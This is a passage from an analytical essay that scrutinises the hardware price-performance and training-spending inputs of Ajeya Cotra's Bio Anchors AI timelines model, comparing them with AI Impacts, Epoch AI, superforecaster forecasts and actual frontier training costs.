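Cotra gave no formula for weighing the two trends, but her answer implies approximate weights. With doubling times in the middle of her ranges, 1.5 and 3.5 years, FLOP per dollar grows by 0.20 orders of magnitude a year on the older trend and 0.086 on the recent one. Her doubling time of 2.5 years means growth of 0.12, which puts 30% of the weight on the older trend and 70% on the recent one. This is consistent with her view that recent data is more informative. But the weights can't be measured, and other reasonable choices change the answer considerably. The doubling time would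 be 3.1 years with 10% of the weight on the older trend, and 2.1 years with 50%.

The argument for giving the older trend any weight is that it has continued through several changes of technology, so a slow decade for silicon may not end it. *Transformative AI and Compute* reproduces a chart, credited to Cotra's report and Wikimedia, that runs from mechanical devices through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. However, the chart shows only four transitions. Integrated circuits have now been dominant for about 50 years, and no successor replaced them when growth slowed after the mid-2000s.

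The A100 is even weaker evidence, because it is a single chip. Cotra later estimated that it provided 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar as the V100, which came out two to three years earlier. That implies a doubling time of 1.3 to 3 years. Most of the improvement was in Tensor Cores, with little in single precision, so the A100 is better evidence about specialized circuits than about computing in general.

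### Which data the trends came from

In the passages that Barnett and Hadshar quote, Cotra named no dataset for either trend. In a passage on algorithmic progress, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she named Hernandez and Brown's paper as her main source and also discussed a 2013 study by Grace. Readers have to infer her sources for hardware prices mostly from the numbers.

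AI Impacts is an obvious candidate for the source of Cotra's ranges. In 2017, it estimated tenfold growth every 10 to 16 years recently and every four years over the previous quarter century. These rates correspond to doubling times of 3.0 to 4.8 years and 1.2 years, both close to Cotra's ranges. But AI Impacts' fast trend ran up to about 2015, while Cotra's ended in the mid-2000s. AI Impacts also measured theoretical peak speed, whereas Cotra wrote of "effective" FLOP. And the doubling time that AI Impacts preferred in its 2020 study, 5.1 years for single precision, is outside her range.

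Barnett cited the Median Group's 2018 analysis, which he said found a doubling time of 3.5 years over the preceding decade. This analysis fits better than AI Impacts' data as the source of the trend, since it covers the same ten years and gives exactly the figure that Cotra compared with the A100. But Epoch AI reported the Median Group's doubling time as 1.5 years, which would rule out the analysis as the source of a three-to-four-year trend. It is unclear why the two accounts differ.

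The only evidence linking the recent trend to either group is that the figures are similar. This is weak evidence, because several ways of measuring GPU prices over that decade give a figure of three to four years, and Cotra may have done her own calculation.

For the older trend, Cotra cited Moore's law, which is a rule of thumb rather than a price series. The five technologies in the Wikimedia chart match those in a chart that Kurzweil popularized, which tracks computing power per dollar back to mechanical calculators. AI Impacts' long-run records cover many of the same generations of machines, so the two may share some underlying data, though this has not been established. The A100 comparison has a direct citation, but only to an unnamed technical adviser.

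If Cotra had kept the same weights but used AI Impacts' doubling time of 5.1 years for the recent trend, her overall doubling time would have been 3.0 years. With the doubling time of 2.5 years that Epoch AI later found for all GPUs, it would have been 2.1 years.

### Foreseeable improvements in silicon

Cotra also approached the question from the other direction, by listing the ways in which silicon chips could become better or cheaper. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes the list, which covers about 20 years:

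| Improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs specialized for deep learning | 6 |
| Manufacturers spread research costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers use chips for longer before they become obsolete | 2 |
| Economies of scale, further specialization and optimization | 2 |
| All combined | 144 |

A 144-fold improvement in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. This is slightly slower than the 2.5-year doubling time Cotra used, which gives a 256-fold improvement over the same period. All five factors are estimates of future gains rather than measurements, so they don't confirm the forecast, but they do show that a 2.5-year doubling time doesn't require a revolution in hardware before 2040.

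Two of the factors on the list depend on chips improving more slowly. When each generation is only a little better than the last, a manufacturer can sell the same design for longer, and a buyer has less reason to replace it. Together these factors are worth a one-time fourfold gain, which would offset some of the progress lost to a slowdown.

The largest factor, the 6x from specialization, combines two changes. Cotra thought that chips with more localized memory could reduce total costs by a factor of about three by bringing the cost of moving data closer to the cost of arithmetic. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could contribute another factor of two. She relied on Christiano's understanding for the trend towards chips that do more arithmetic per unit of communication.

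The factor of three looks high. If communication accounts for 75% of a GPU's cost and arithmetic for 25%, cutting the cost of communication to match arithmetic only halves the total. Over Cotra's range of 70% to 80% for communication, the saving is between 1.7x and 2.5x. A threefold saving would require communication to become cheaper than arithmetic, or arithmetic to become cheaper too. Equalizing the two costs and switching to 8-bit numbers would therefore give 3.3x to 5x. The gain from 8-bit numbers is also uncertain in practice. Meta's largest Llama 4 model trained in 8-bit precision, but each chip did no more useful work than in a typical 16-bit run.

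A one-time gain raises the average rate of improvement most in the early decades. If the recent trend continues, with FLOP per dollar doubling every 3.5 years, and specialization adds the full 6x, the total improvement over 20 years is about 315-fold, a doubling every 2.4 years. Over 50 years the average doubling time lengthens to 3.0 years, because the 6x doesn't repeat. So the recent trend and specialization could justify Cotra's rate until about 2040 without the older trend. This holds only if the recent trend doesn't already include much specialization, which it would if it counted Tensor Cores.

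The original argument may also double count progress from specialization. The A100 improved on the V100 largely through faster Tensor Cores, which are specialized for deep learning. If Cotra raised the long-run growth rate because of the A100 and also expected a separate 6x gain from specialized chips, the forecast would count some of the same progress twice.

### The ceiling

The foreseeable improvements fall far short of the model's ceiling. A 144-fold gain from the 2020 level of 10^17 FLOP per dollar would reach about 1.4 x 10^19, and the ceiling is roughly 70,000 times higher. The itemized improvements account for 2.2 of the 7 orders of magnitude between the 2020 level and the ceiling.

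For the rest, Cotra relied on unforeseen improvements to silicon and on a move to a different kind of hardware. She singled out optical computing, which uses light to process information, and thought three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing were more distant. She was willing to bet that FLOP per dollar would eventually pass the plateau she expected for silicon, possibly by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of the report, on which Cotra gave feedback, lists as a possible weakness that the report ignores new technologies such as optical computing. Cotra did consider them, but she did not estimate when any of them would be ready or how much each would contribute.

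*Transformative AI and Compute* notes that the model's ceiling allows half as many orders of magnitude of progress by 2100 as computing achieved between the 1960s and the 2020s. This comparison makes the ceiling look moderate but doesn't justify it, because past progress doesn't show how much is left.

Electricity prices give a rough check on the ceiling of 10^24 operations per dollar. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 x 10^7 joules, so even if the chips were free, each joule would have to power about 2.8 x 10^16 operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak and draws around 700 watts, which works out to 1.4 x 10^12 operations per joule. Reaching the ceiling at that electricity price would therefore take chips at least 20,000 times more energy-efficient. If speed per watt kept doubling every three years, as Epoch AI found for machine-learning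 GPUs, this would take 43 years.

### How much confidence Cotra had in the forecast

Cotra considered the hardware price estimates the most likely of the report's quantitative estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because people in the semiconductor industry regularly publish detailed forecasts of cost-efficiency, and she had neither read that literature nor interviewed any hardware experts. She thought most of the other estimates had far more absolute uncertainty. Hadshar also quotes her as expecting that a conversation with an expert could easily change her mind. She was most confident in the forecast up to about 2040 and much less confident after that, which is also roughly when her list of foreseeable improvements runs out.

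She still considered the ceiling an open question in 2021, when she told Filan she would be very excited to see somebody work out where, when and why hardware progress will end.

### Barnett's objection

Barnett argued in February 2022 that a 2.5-year halving time was too optimistic. He thought the durability of the older trend was a weak reason to expect faster growth, and that the A100 was a particularly weak one. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. He gave about a 20% chance that progress would robustly speed up over the next 20 years and then hold that pace for another 30, which left about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

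Barnett's main explanation for the slowdown was the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, which let chips run faster without overheating. After it ended, the speed of ordinary processors on a single task improved much more slowly. He also pointed to a slowdown in the world's fastest supercomputers. Neither trend directly measures the cost of training. GPUs gain speed mainly by doing many operations at once, which suits neural networks well. One reader replied that specialized chips, better networking and lower precision could make the price of AI computation fall faster than the price of computation in general, at least for the next few years and maybe for ten.

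The disagreement matters more in some years than in others. The table extends both rates from Cotra's 2025 level, without the gradual slowing near the ceiling.

| Year | Halving every 2.5 years (FLOP per dollar) | Halving every 3.5 years (FLOP per dollar) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0 x 10^17 | 4.0 x 10^17 | 1 |
| 2040 | 2.6 x 10^19 | 7.8 x 10^18 | 3.3 |
| 2050 | 4.1 x 10^20 | 5.7 x 10^19 | 7.2 |
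| 2075 | 4.2 x 10^23 | 8.0 x 10^21 | 53 |
| 2100 | 10^24 (ceiling) | 10^24 (ceiling) | 1 |

Barnett thought that fast hardware progress was the main reason the model reached such extreme amounts of computation by the end of the century. But growth at the recent rate also reaches the ceiling just before 2100, so his argument about the end of the century holds only if growth slows below that rate. If prices halved every five years, a dollar would buy about 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP in 2100, about 1/75 of the ceiling.

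A commenter from the chip industry gave a reason to expect such a slowdown. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as a year of world economic output by about 2080. If chip makers instead spent a constant share of the world economy on factories, and progress depended on that spending, a 3.5-year doubling time for FLOP per dollar would lengthen to about 20 years.

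Another reader replied that factories had also become more productive, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly stable. The commenter answered that the limit remains, because nobody can build a fiftieth of a factory, and a much cheaper factory would lose more in output than it saved in cost. The four-year figure is uncertain. Another estimate the commenter mentioned, for 2001 to 2014, implies that factory costs doubled every 5.5 years, which would move the crossover to after 2100.

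Later evidence favours Cotra over Barnett on the recent rate, since the 470 GPUs Epoch AI studied improved at almost exactly her rate. Her rate may therefore have required only that existing growth continue, rather than the acceleration Barnett considered unlikely. No one yet knows whether that growth can continue for 50 years.

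## How the report set its spending forecast

In Cotra's spending forecast, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. Spending then doubles about every two years, reaching roughly $100 billion by 2040, and in the long run levels off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year. These figures cover only the computation in the final run, and only the growth up to 2025 can be compared directly with OpenAI's measurements.

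### A billion-dollar run by 2025

The starting point is the StarCraft program AlphaStar. Cotra took its final training run to be the most expensive in any published paper, at roughly $1 million, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she put the computation at about 1.3 x 10^23 FLOP, so the cost agrees with the report's hardware price of roughly 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Getting from there to 2025 takes ten doublings in five years, or one every six months:

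$1 million x 2^10 = $1.02 billion

AlphaStar's training compute is uncertain, but this hardly affects the result. The required doubling time would be 5.5 months if the true starting cost was half the estimate, and 6.7 months if it was twice the estimate.

Cotra wrote that a $1 billion run "would require" spending to double about every six months, and that this fitted both the recent pace of growth and the resources of companies such as Google. She therefore appears to have worked out the doubling time from the $1 billion figure and then judged it plausible, rather than extending a measured growth rate to 2025.

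The argument for $1 billion is mainly about what companies would pay before AI earned them much money. Cotra thought excitement about deep learning was enough for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on runs that produced only promising research results or very modest commercial value. Her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) quotes her as expecting that beyond about $1 billion, even very well-resourced laboratories would find it noticeably harder to raise money and justify the expense. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, so a $1 billion run would have cost less than 1% of either company's cash.

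Cotra also thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. These figures are well above a path that starts from AlphaStar's $1 million, probably because she expected the largest runs to be secret. She guessed that the largest run for an unreleased or proprietary model, such as one behind Google Translate, was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's and had cost $2 million to $8 million. Her forecasts are also about when runs are completed, and she expected a considerable delay before a record run was published.

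The table shows two paths in which spending doubles every six months. One starts from AlphaStar's cost and the other from $5 million, the middle of her range for unreleased runs.

| Date | From $1 million | From $5 million | Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2020 | $1 million | $5 million | |
| End of 2020 | $4 million | $20 million | At least $20 million |
| End of 2021 | $16 million | $80 million | At least $80 million |
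| End of 2022 | $64 million | $320 million | |
| End of 2023 | $256 million | $1.3 billion | |
| End of 2024 | $1.0 billion | $5.1 billion | $1 billion |

The three forecasts don't fit a single six-month doubling trend. Spending that starts at $5 million matches both milestones but reaches $1 billion more than a year early, while spending that starts at $1 million reaches $1 billion on time but is only a fifth of the forecast at both milestones. If unreleased runs already cost $2 million to $8 million in early 2020, spending had to double only every 7 to 9 months to reach $1 billion by 2025. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports an eight-month doubling time for the largest models, so the slower trend is closer to what happened.

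### What links the forecast to OpenAI

Hadshar's post, co-written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the $1 billion figure as consistent with the recent growth in spending reported in OpenAI's 2018 post. The sentence it quotes from Cotra in support mentions only "what I understand of the recent pace of spending scaleup", without naming OpenAI, Carey or Garfinkel. The original may have linked those words to OpenAI's post, which would explain why Hadshar named it, but the quotation would not show the link. Either way, Cotra almost certainly knew of OpenAI's analysis from her discussions with Amodei.

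Hadshar also describes OpenAI's trend as growth in the cost of training runs, and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of OpenAI's 3.4. But OpenAI's trend measures operations, and part of the growth came from cheaper hardware. If hardware prices fell at the rates in AI Impacts' two trends, OpenAI's data implies that spending doubled every 3.7 to 4.4 months. In Cotra's forecast, spending doubles every six months and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so training compute doubles every 5.0 months, compared with 3.4 months in OpenAI's trend.

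Spending that doubles every six months grows about 1,000-fold over five years, while OpenAI's trend implies growth of 12,000-fold to 77,000-fold. "Consistent" can therefore only mean that OpenAI's data made a six-month doubling time look achievable, not that the data gave that rate.

### How heavily Cotra discounted the trend

The gap is much larger if the trend starts from the last point in OpenAI's data. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million in October 2017. If spending had continued to grow at the rate OpenAI's data implies, the cost of the largest training run would have reached $1 billion between November 2019 and April 2020, about five years before Cotra's date.

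| Date | OpenAI's trend, starting from $10 million | Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion | $1 million |
| January 2025 | $7 trillion to $110 trillion | $1 billion |

The lower figure in each range applies if price-performance grows tenfold every four years, and the higher figure applies if that growth takes twelve years. By 2025, Cotra's forecast is four to five orders of magnitude below the trend.

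Most of this discount comes from the starting level. In January 2020 the trend was already 600 to 1,400 times Cotra's starting cost, and the slower growth she assumed for the next five years widened the gap by a further factor of only 11 to 77. Part of the difference in starting level comes from how AlphaGo Zero's cost was calculated. At the report's hardware price, the computation OpenAI counted for AlphaGo Zero cost about $1.6 million, a sixth of Carey's figure. Epoch AI cites a higher estimate of $2.8 million by Cotra and Davidson. Starting the trend from $2.8 million delays the $1 billion run, but only until the second half of 2020 at the latest.

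The rest of the difference in level arose because the largest published runs had stopped growing. According to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra worked on the report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, so she could see what had happened after OpenAI's data ended. AlphaStar, the run she treated as the largest published, used slightly less computation than OpenAI had counted for AlphaGo Zero two years earlier. GPT-3 used about 1.9 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, but at her rate of hardware progress a dollar bought about twice as much computation by May 2020. On these figures, spending on the largest published run hadn't increased in more than two and a half years. Epoch AI later estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost $1.5 million, a record that no published system broke for about four years.

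A six-month doubling time doesn't seem to describe the "recent pace" of such a flat series, but it does fit the average over a longer period. Between AlexNet in September 2012 and GPT-3 in May 2020, the computation in the largest runs grew about 600,000-fold, or 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. Subtracting Cotra's rate of 0.12 for cheaper hardware leaves 0.63 for spending, a doubling every 5.7 months. She may have had an average like this in mind, or she may have rounded down OpenAI's rate because she expected it to slow.

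Her guess about unreleased models also suggests how spending could have kept growing while the published record stayed flat, if companies had begun keeping their largest runs secret. But OpenAI had already suspected in 2018 that some runs were unpublished. Secret runs in 2020 would therefore be evidence of growth only if they were larger than those of 2017, and nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were.

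Epoch AI later estimated that spending grew more slowly than Cotra's six-month doubling time, which is equivalent to 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. Across 124 notable systems from 2009 to 2022, the estimated cost of the final training run grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56), doubling about every 7.4 months. For large-scale systems from late 2015 onwards, it grew by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (interval 0.1 to 0.4). Cotra's rate is above both intervals.

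The forecast to 2025 therefore combines all three kinds of reasoning. The starting cost of $1 million came from data more recent than OpenAI's, and it accounts for most of the discount from OpenAI's trend. The $1 billion target came mainly from what companies could afford. Cotra used judgement to connect the two, deciding that spending would start growing quickly again after a period in which the published record was flat. Her forecast looks very cautious compared with OpenAI's trend but bold given the two years before she wrote it.

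### From $1 billion to $100 billion

For the years from 2025 to 2040, Cotra imagined a company that had already trained a $1 billion model and saw a chance to build a transformative one. Hadshar quotes the argument, which goes from the company's finances to the cost of a single run:

1. The largest technology companies could quickly put tens of billions of dollars into a sufficiently lucrative project. Microsoft, Alphabet and Apple each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. Only a few senior people at each company would have to agree to spend it.
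2. A company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project. These companies were typically worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion, so borrowing could add $100 billion to $500 billion.
3. If AI kept progressing, the companies would grow as a share of the economy over the next 20 years, and so would their ability to borrow and attract investors.
4. By about 2040, a company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project.
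5. The whole project, including salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments, might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation in the final run. This leaves about $100 billion for the final run.

A company with $100 billion in cash that borrowed another $100 billion to $500 billion would have $200 billion to $600 billion. Dividing the smaller sum by 10 and the larger by 2 gives a final training run of $20 billion to $300 billion. Spending would have to double every 3.5 years to reach the lower figure by 2040 and every 1.8 years to reach the higher one, so company finances alone are not enough to determine the growth rate.

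The argument also addresses only the most a company could raise, but the forecast is of what somebody would be willing to pay. Cotra connected the two by assuming that the company had a strong incentive to spend because it saw a transformative model within reach. If companies in the 2030s considered such a model unlikely, they could have just as much money available but spend far less of it on one run.

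The hardware for a training run costs more than the run itself, because the run uses up only part of the hardware's value. Epoch AI says that Cotra assumed chips last two years. Hadshar describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants seemed to agree that it was unwise to run an experiment for more than a few months. A three-month run uses an eighth of a chip's two-year life, so a $100 billion run would need about $800 billion of hardware. That is more than the $200 billion to $600 billion in cash and borrowing. A company could use the same chips for experiments and for serving customers, or rent them from several cloud providers, but somebody would still have to pay for the hardware in advance.

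The report also explains the growth rate in two ways. In one passage, Cotra inferred a doubling time of about two years from spending growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. In another, which Epoch AI quotes, she assumed that growth would slow to a two-year doubling time and gave $100 billion by 2040 as the result. Epoch AI interprets the rate as a return to the long-run trend in computing hardware. If so, the company finances show that companies could afford this growth, but the rate wasn't derived from them.

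The exact doubling time between those two sums is 2.26 years. Her spreadsheet later had 2.5 years, which Epoch AI thought might be an update, and Cotra confirmed to Hadshar that 2.5 was a reasonable figure for the growth from 2025 onwards. The rounding makes a noticeable difference by 2040:

| Doubling time from 2025 | Cost of the largest run in 2040 |
|---|---|
| 2 years | $181 billion |
| 2.26 years | $100 billion |
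| 2.5 years | $64 billion |

In the forecast, spending grows fourfold a year for the five years to 2025, then growth abruptly slows to between 32% and 41% a year. Cotra explained why growth would slow at about $1 billion, but a real slowdown would probably be more gradual, and no one could tell from the OpenAI data when it would begin.

Epoch AI's best guess is that spending will grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. This is close to Cotra's rate after 2025, but only partly independent of it. The estimate from Epoch's historical data was 0.39. Epoch's author lowered this to 0.3 after considering Lohn and Musser's projection, Cotra's reasoning and how much companies could spend, and then to 0.2 to defer more to Cotra.

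### The ceiling of 1% of GDP

For the long run, Cotra used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as guides to what a country will spend on a single technology. She estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and that Apollo cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years.

| Project | Cotra's total | Average per year | Peak year, Congressional Research Service |
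|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1.7% of a year's GDP | 0.34% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 3.6% of a year's GDP | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Her average for Apollo is more than twice the Congressional Research Service's figure for its most expensive year, so it is probably too high.

*Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes her comparison as about 0.5% of GDP for four years, which she raised to as much as 1% for up to five years because AI would be more valuable economically and strategically. Spending 1% a year for five years totals 5% of one year's GDP. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final run, the run costs 1% of a year's GDP. Her range for that ratio is 2 to 10, which would put the run's cost between 0.5% and 2.5%.

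Without the upward adjustment, the ceiling would be about a third as high. Both historical projects peaked at 0.4% of GDP a year, and four years at that rate is 1.6% of one year's GDP. Dividing that by the same ratio of five leaves about 0.3% for the final run. Spending that doubles every two years would reach this lower ceiling about three and a half years sooner.

In 2021, 1% of US GDP was $233 billion. Cotra assumed 3% annual growth, based on the US average over recent decades, which would raise that figure to about $410 billion in 2040 and $2.4 trillion in 2100. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 would reach the ceiling of 1% of GDP in the early 2040s if it doubled every two years, or in the late 2040s if it doubled every 2.5 years. The model gradually slows spending growth near the ceiling, so Epoch AI estimates that GDP becomes the main limit earlier, around 2035.

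The two historical projects were government programmes, while the argument for $100 billion by 2040 is about companies. Alphabet's entire revenue in 2021 was $258 billion, only slightly more than that year's ceiling of 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI considered it implausible that Alphabet would spend most of its revenue on a single run at the time, but very plausible that somebody would spend that much ten or more years later. It put the chance of a $200 billion run by 2035 at between 10% and 50%.

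Economic growth could also exceed the assumed 3% before AI becomes transformative in Cotra's sense. If earlier AI systems made the economy grow faster, 1% of GDP would be a larger sum, and the systems' owners would have more reason to spend it. Some participants in the 2022 tournament argued that AI's effect on the economy might raise the limit on spending arbitrarily high.

Carey's ceiling, from two years earlier, was also 1% of US GDP and was based on the same two projects. *Transformative AI and Compute* presents the two ceilings together but doesn't claim that one came from the other. Carey's was a fixed $200 billion that marked the end of OpenAI's trend, while Cotra's grows with the economy and limits a much slower rise in spending. Their figures for the historical projects also differ, which suggests that Cotra made a separate estimate, although she could have read Carey's post and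 redone the numbers. Two people could easily have arrived at the same ceiling independently, since the two projects are obvious examples of very large national efforts and 1% is a round number.

Carey and Garfinkel don't appear in the passages on spending that Hadshar quotes from the report. But a team in the 2022 tournament cited an AI Impacts post whose figures match Carey's. The team used the post to argue that growth on OpenAI's trend couldn't last, and gave this as a reason to forecast less spending than Cotra had.

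## The effect of the two inputs on the forecast, and how they compare with events

Multiplying Cotra's forecasts of computation per dollar and spending gives the most computation anyone could afford for one training run. For 2040, 2.6 x 10^19 FLOP per dollar and $100 billion give 2.6 x 10^30 FLOP. Using the price trend AI Impacts considered best for single precision would lower this about eightfold. Using the spending forecasts a group of experienced forecasters made in 2022 would lower it more than 800-fold. By 2025 the largest known run had cost about 40% of what Cotra expected, but it used slightly more computation than her two forecasts imply.

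### Changing one input at a time

The table starts with Cotra's inputs, then replaces them with AI Impacts' 2020 price trends, and then with the median forecasts of the 2022 group of superforecasters. Every trend starts in 2025 and grows at a constant rate.

| Inputs | FLOP per dollar, 2040 | Largest run, 2040 | Affordable FLOP, 2040 | Compared with Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.6 x 10^19 | $100 billion | 2.6 x 10^30 | |
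| AI Impacts, single precision (tenfold in 17 years) | 3.1 x 10^18 | $100 billion | 3.1 x 10^29 | 8 times lower |
| AI Impacts, half precision (tenfold in 10 years) | 1.3 x 10^19 | $100 billion | 1.3 x 10^30 | 2 times lower |
| AI Impacts, half-precision fused multiply-add (tenfold in 5 years) | 4.0 x 10^20 | $100 billion | 4.0 x 10^31 | 16 times higher |
| Superforecasters' prices | 8.8 x 10^18 | $100 billion | 8.8 x 10^29 | 3 times lower |
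| Superforecasters' spending | 2.6 x 10^19 | $120 million | 3.1 x 10^27 | 830 times lower |
| Superforecasters' prices and spending | 8.8 x 10^18 | $120 million | 1.1 x 10^27 | 2,400 times lower |

A forecaster who used the price trends in AI Impacts' 2020 study could have reached a figure between one-eighth of Cotra's and 16 times hers, depending on the kind of arithmetic. Her rate is between AI Impacts' two half-precision trends.

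An eightfold difference in computation changes the forecast date by only a few years. On the 17-year trend, affordable computation would reach Cotra's 2040 level in about 2045 if spending kept growing at the same rate. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation a model requires every 2 to 3.5 years, and a three-year halving time would shorten the delay from about five years to about three.

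OpenAI's measurements have less influence on the result for 2040. They could support the $1 billion forecast for 2025, but the $100 billion forecast for 2040 came from company finances. If Cotra had used her conservative figure of $300 million for 2025 and kept the same growth rate, the largest run in 2040 would cost $30 billion, and affordable computation would be about two years behind her forecast.

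### The superforecasters' inputs

The 2022 forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October that year. The 169 participants were 89 experts on existential risks and 80 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the tournament's questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, so Hadshar put the answers into the model to see how its output would change. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions, and too few AI experts answered them for a separate analysis.

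Nobody in the tournament forecast a doubling time. The organisers asked what the lowest price of a gigaFLOPS would be, and how much the largest AI experiment would spend on computation, by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar took the median answers for 2024 and 2050 and calculated the constant growth rate between them:

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 x 10^18 in 2025 (2022 update) | 7 x 10^17 in 2024 |
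| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The 2,400-fold difference in affordable computation is calculated as if the superforecasters' 2024 figures were for 2025. Dating them correctly reduces the difference to about 1,900-fold. Either way, nearly all of it comes from spending. The superforecasters' starting figure for spending is 29 times lower than Cotra's, and their slower growth lowers the 2040 figure by another factor of 29. The comparison also uses Cotra's original hardware estimate. With her 2022 correction, the difference is about 23,000-fold.

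Hadshar's results for the full model, which also include the superforecasters' view of algorithms, are less extreme:

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

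Using the superforecasters' inputs moves the median about 40 years later. The shift would be larger if the superforecasters had not expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, which offsets a 4- to 34-fold difference in computation by 2040. But they were asked about image classification, a narrow task on which Cotra expected faster progress than on a transformative model. Hadshar found that growth in spending after 2025 was the largest single cause of the difference in results.

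Hadshar treats the aggressive and conservative rows as the ends of a 90% interval, but they are probably further apart than that. The aggressive row combines the superforecasters' 5th percentile for prices with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms, and all three would rarely turn out that favourable together unless they were correlated.

The experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's by about an order of magnitude, but mostly led to similar results. The exception was their most aggressive set, which gave a 51% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's inputs gave.

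The superforecasters didn't accept the model itself. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The 2090 median date is therefore the model's result with slower growth in prices and spending, not the superforecasters' own forecast.

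### Why the spending forecasts were so low

Most of the low forecasts multiplied the 2022 cost of training runs by a modest factor. Teams argued that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. One team suggested that recent spending had been partly for show.

The team that cited what was probably Carey's post pointed out that spending on OpenAI's trend would pass the budgets of even the largest companies by 2023 or 2024. It added that a run on the trend in 2021 would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, the same range that Lyzhov gave, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Both points are good evidence that the trend had broken, but they don't support a forecast of $35 million. Even Carey's lower ceiling, $20 billion for a company, would easily allow a $1 billion run,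 and the calculation doesn't imply that spending will stop growing once it falls behind the trend.

The $35 million forecast was probably already wrong when the tournament closed. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at an estimated cost of $40 million, but didn't release it until March 2023. Cotra had warned about this kind of delay. Hadshar found no sign that the superforecasters had considered unreleased models, although the question covered them.

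Their longer forecast was also too low. Spending that starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years would reach about $300 million in 2050, but the largest training run of 2025 already cost more than that.

The price forecasts left out the bulk discounts that Cotra included in 2022, because participants had to forecast a chip's retail price at its release. Hadshar thought this explained most of the gap in FLOP per dollar, but a discount of a factor of 2 to 3 explains only roughly half of a 5.4-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. Outdated data also contributed. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures, and another participant complained that many had relied on an old Wikipedia article mentioned in the question. As a result, some forecasters predicted future prices worse than those already available.

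### Single values for uncertain inputs

Cotra's model uses a probability distribution for the computation that a transformative model requires, but single values for the growth of price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Barnett and Hobbhahn both objected that this hides uncertainty. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Hobbhahn's argument that the model is overconfident because it treats such variables as fixed when they should be distributions that change over time.

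The assumed doubling time has a small effect at first and a larger one later. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.0 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for data-centre chips, it will be 2.9 times higher in 2030 than if it doubles every 5.1 years, as in AI Impacts' single-precision trend. By 2050 the ratio is about 190. A model with one fixed rate leaves out this uncertainty, so it gives too little probability to both very early and very late dates.

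The usual reply is that the distribution of training requirements matters more than either input. Hadshar agrees that if the requirements are low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very short timelines.

### What the largest runs have cost

The cost of a training run depends heavily on how it is calculated. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts the amortized cost of OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4 at $40 million, including energy. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million.

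| Model | Release | Estimated cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $2 million to $12 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million |

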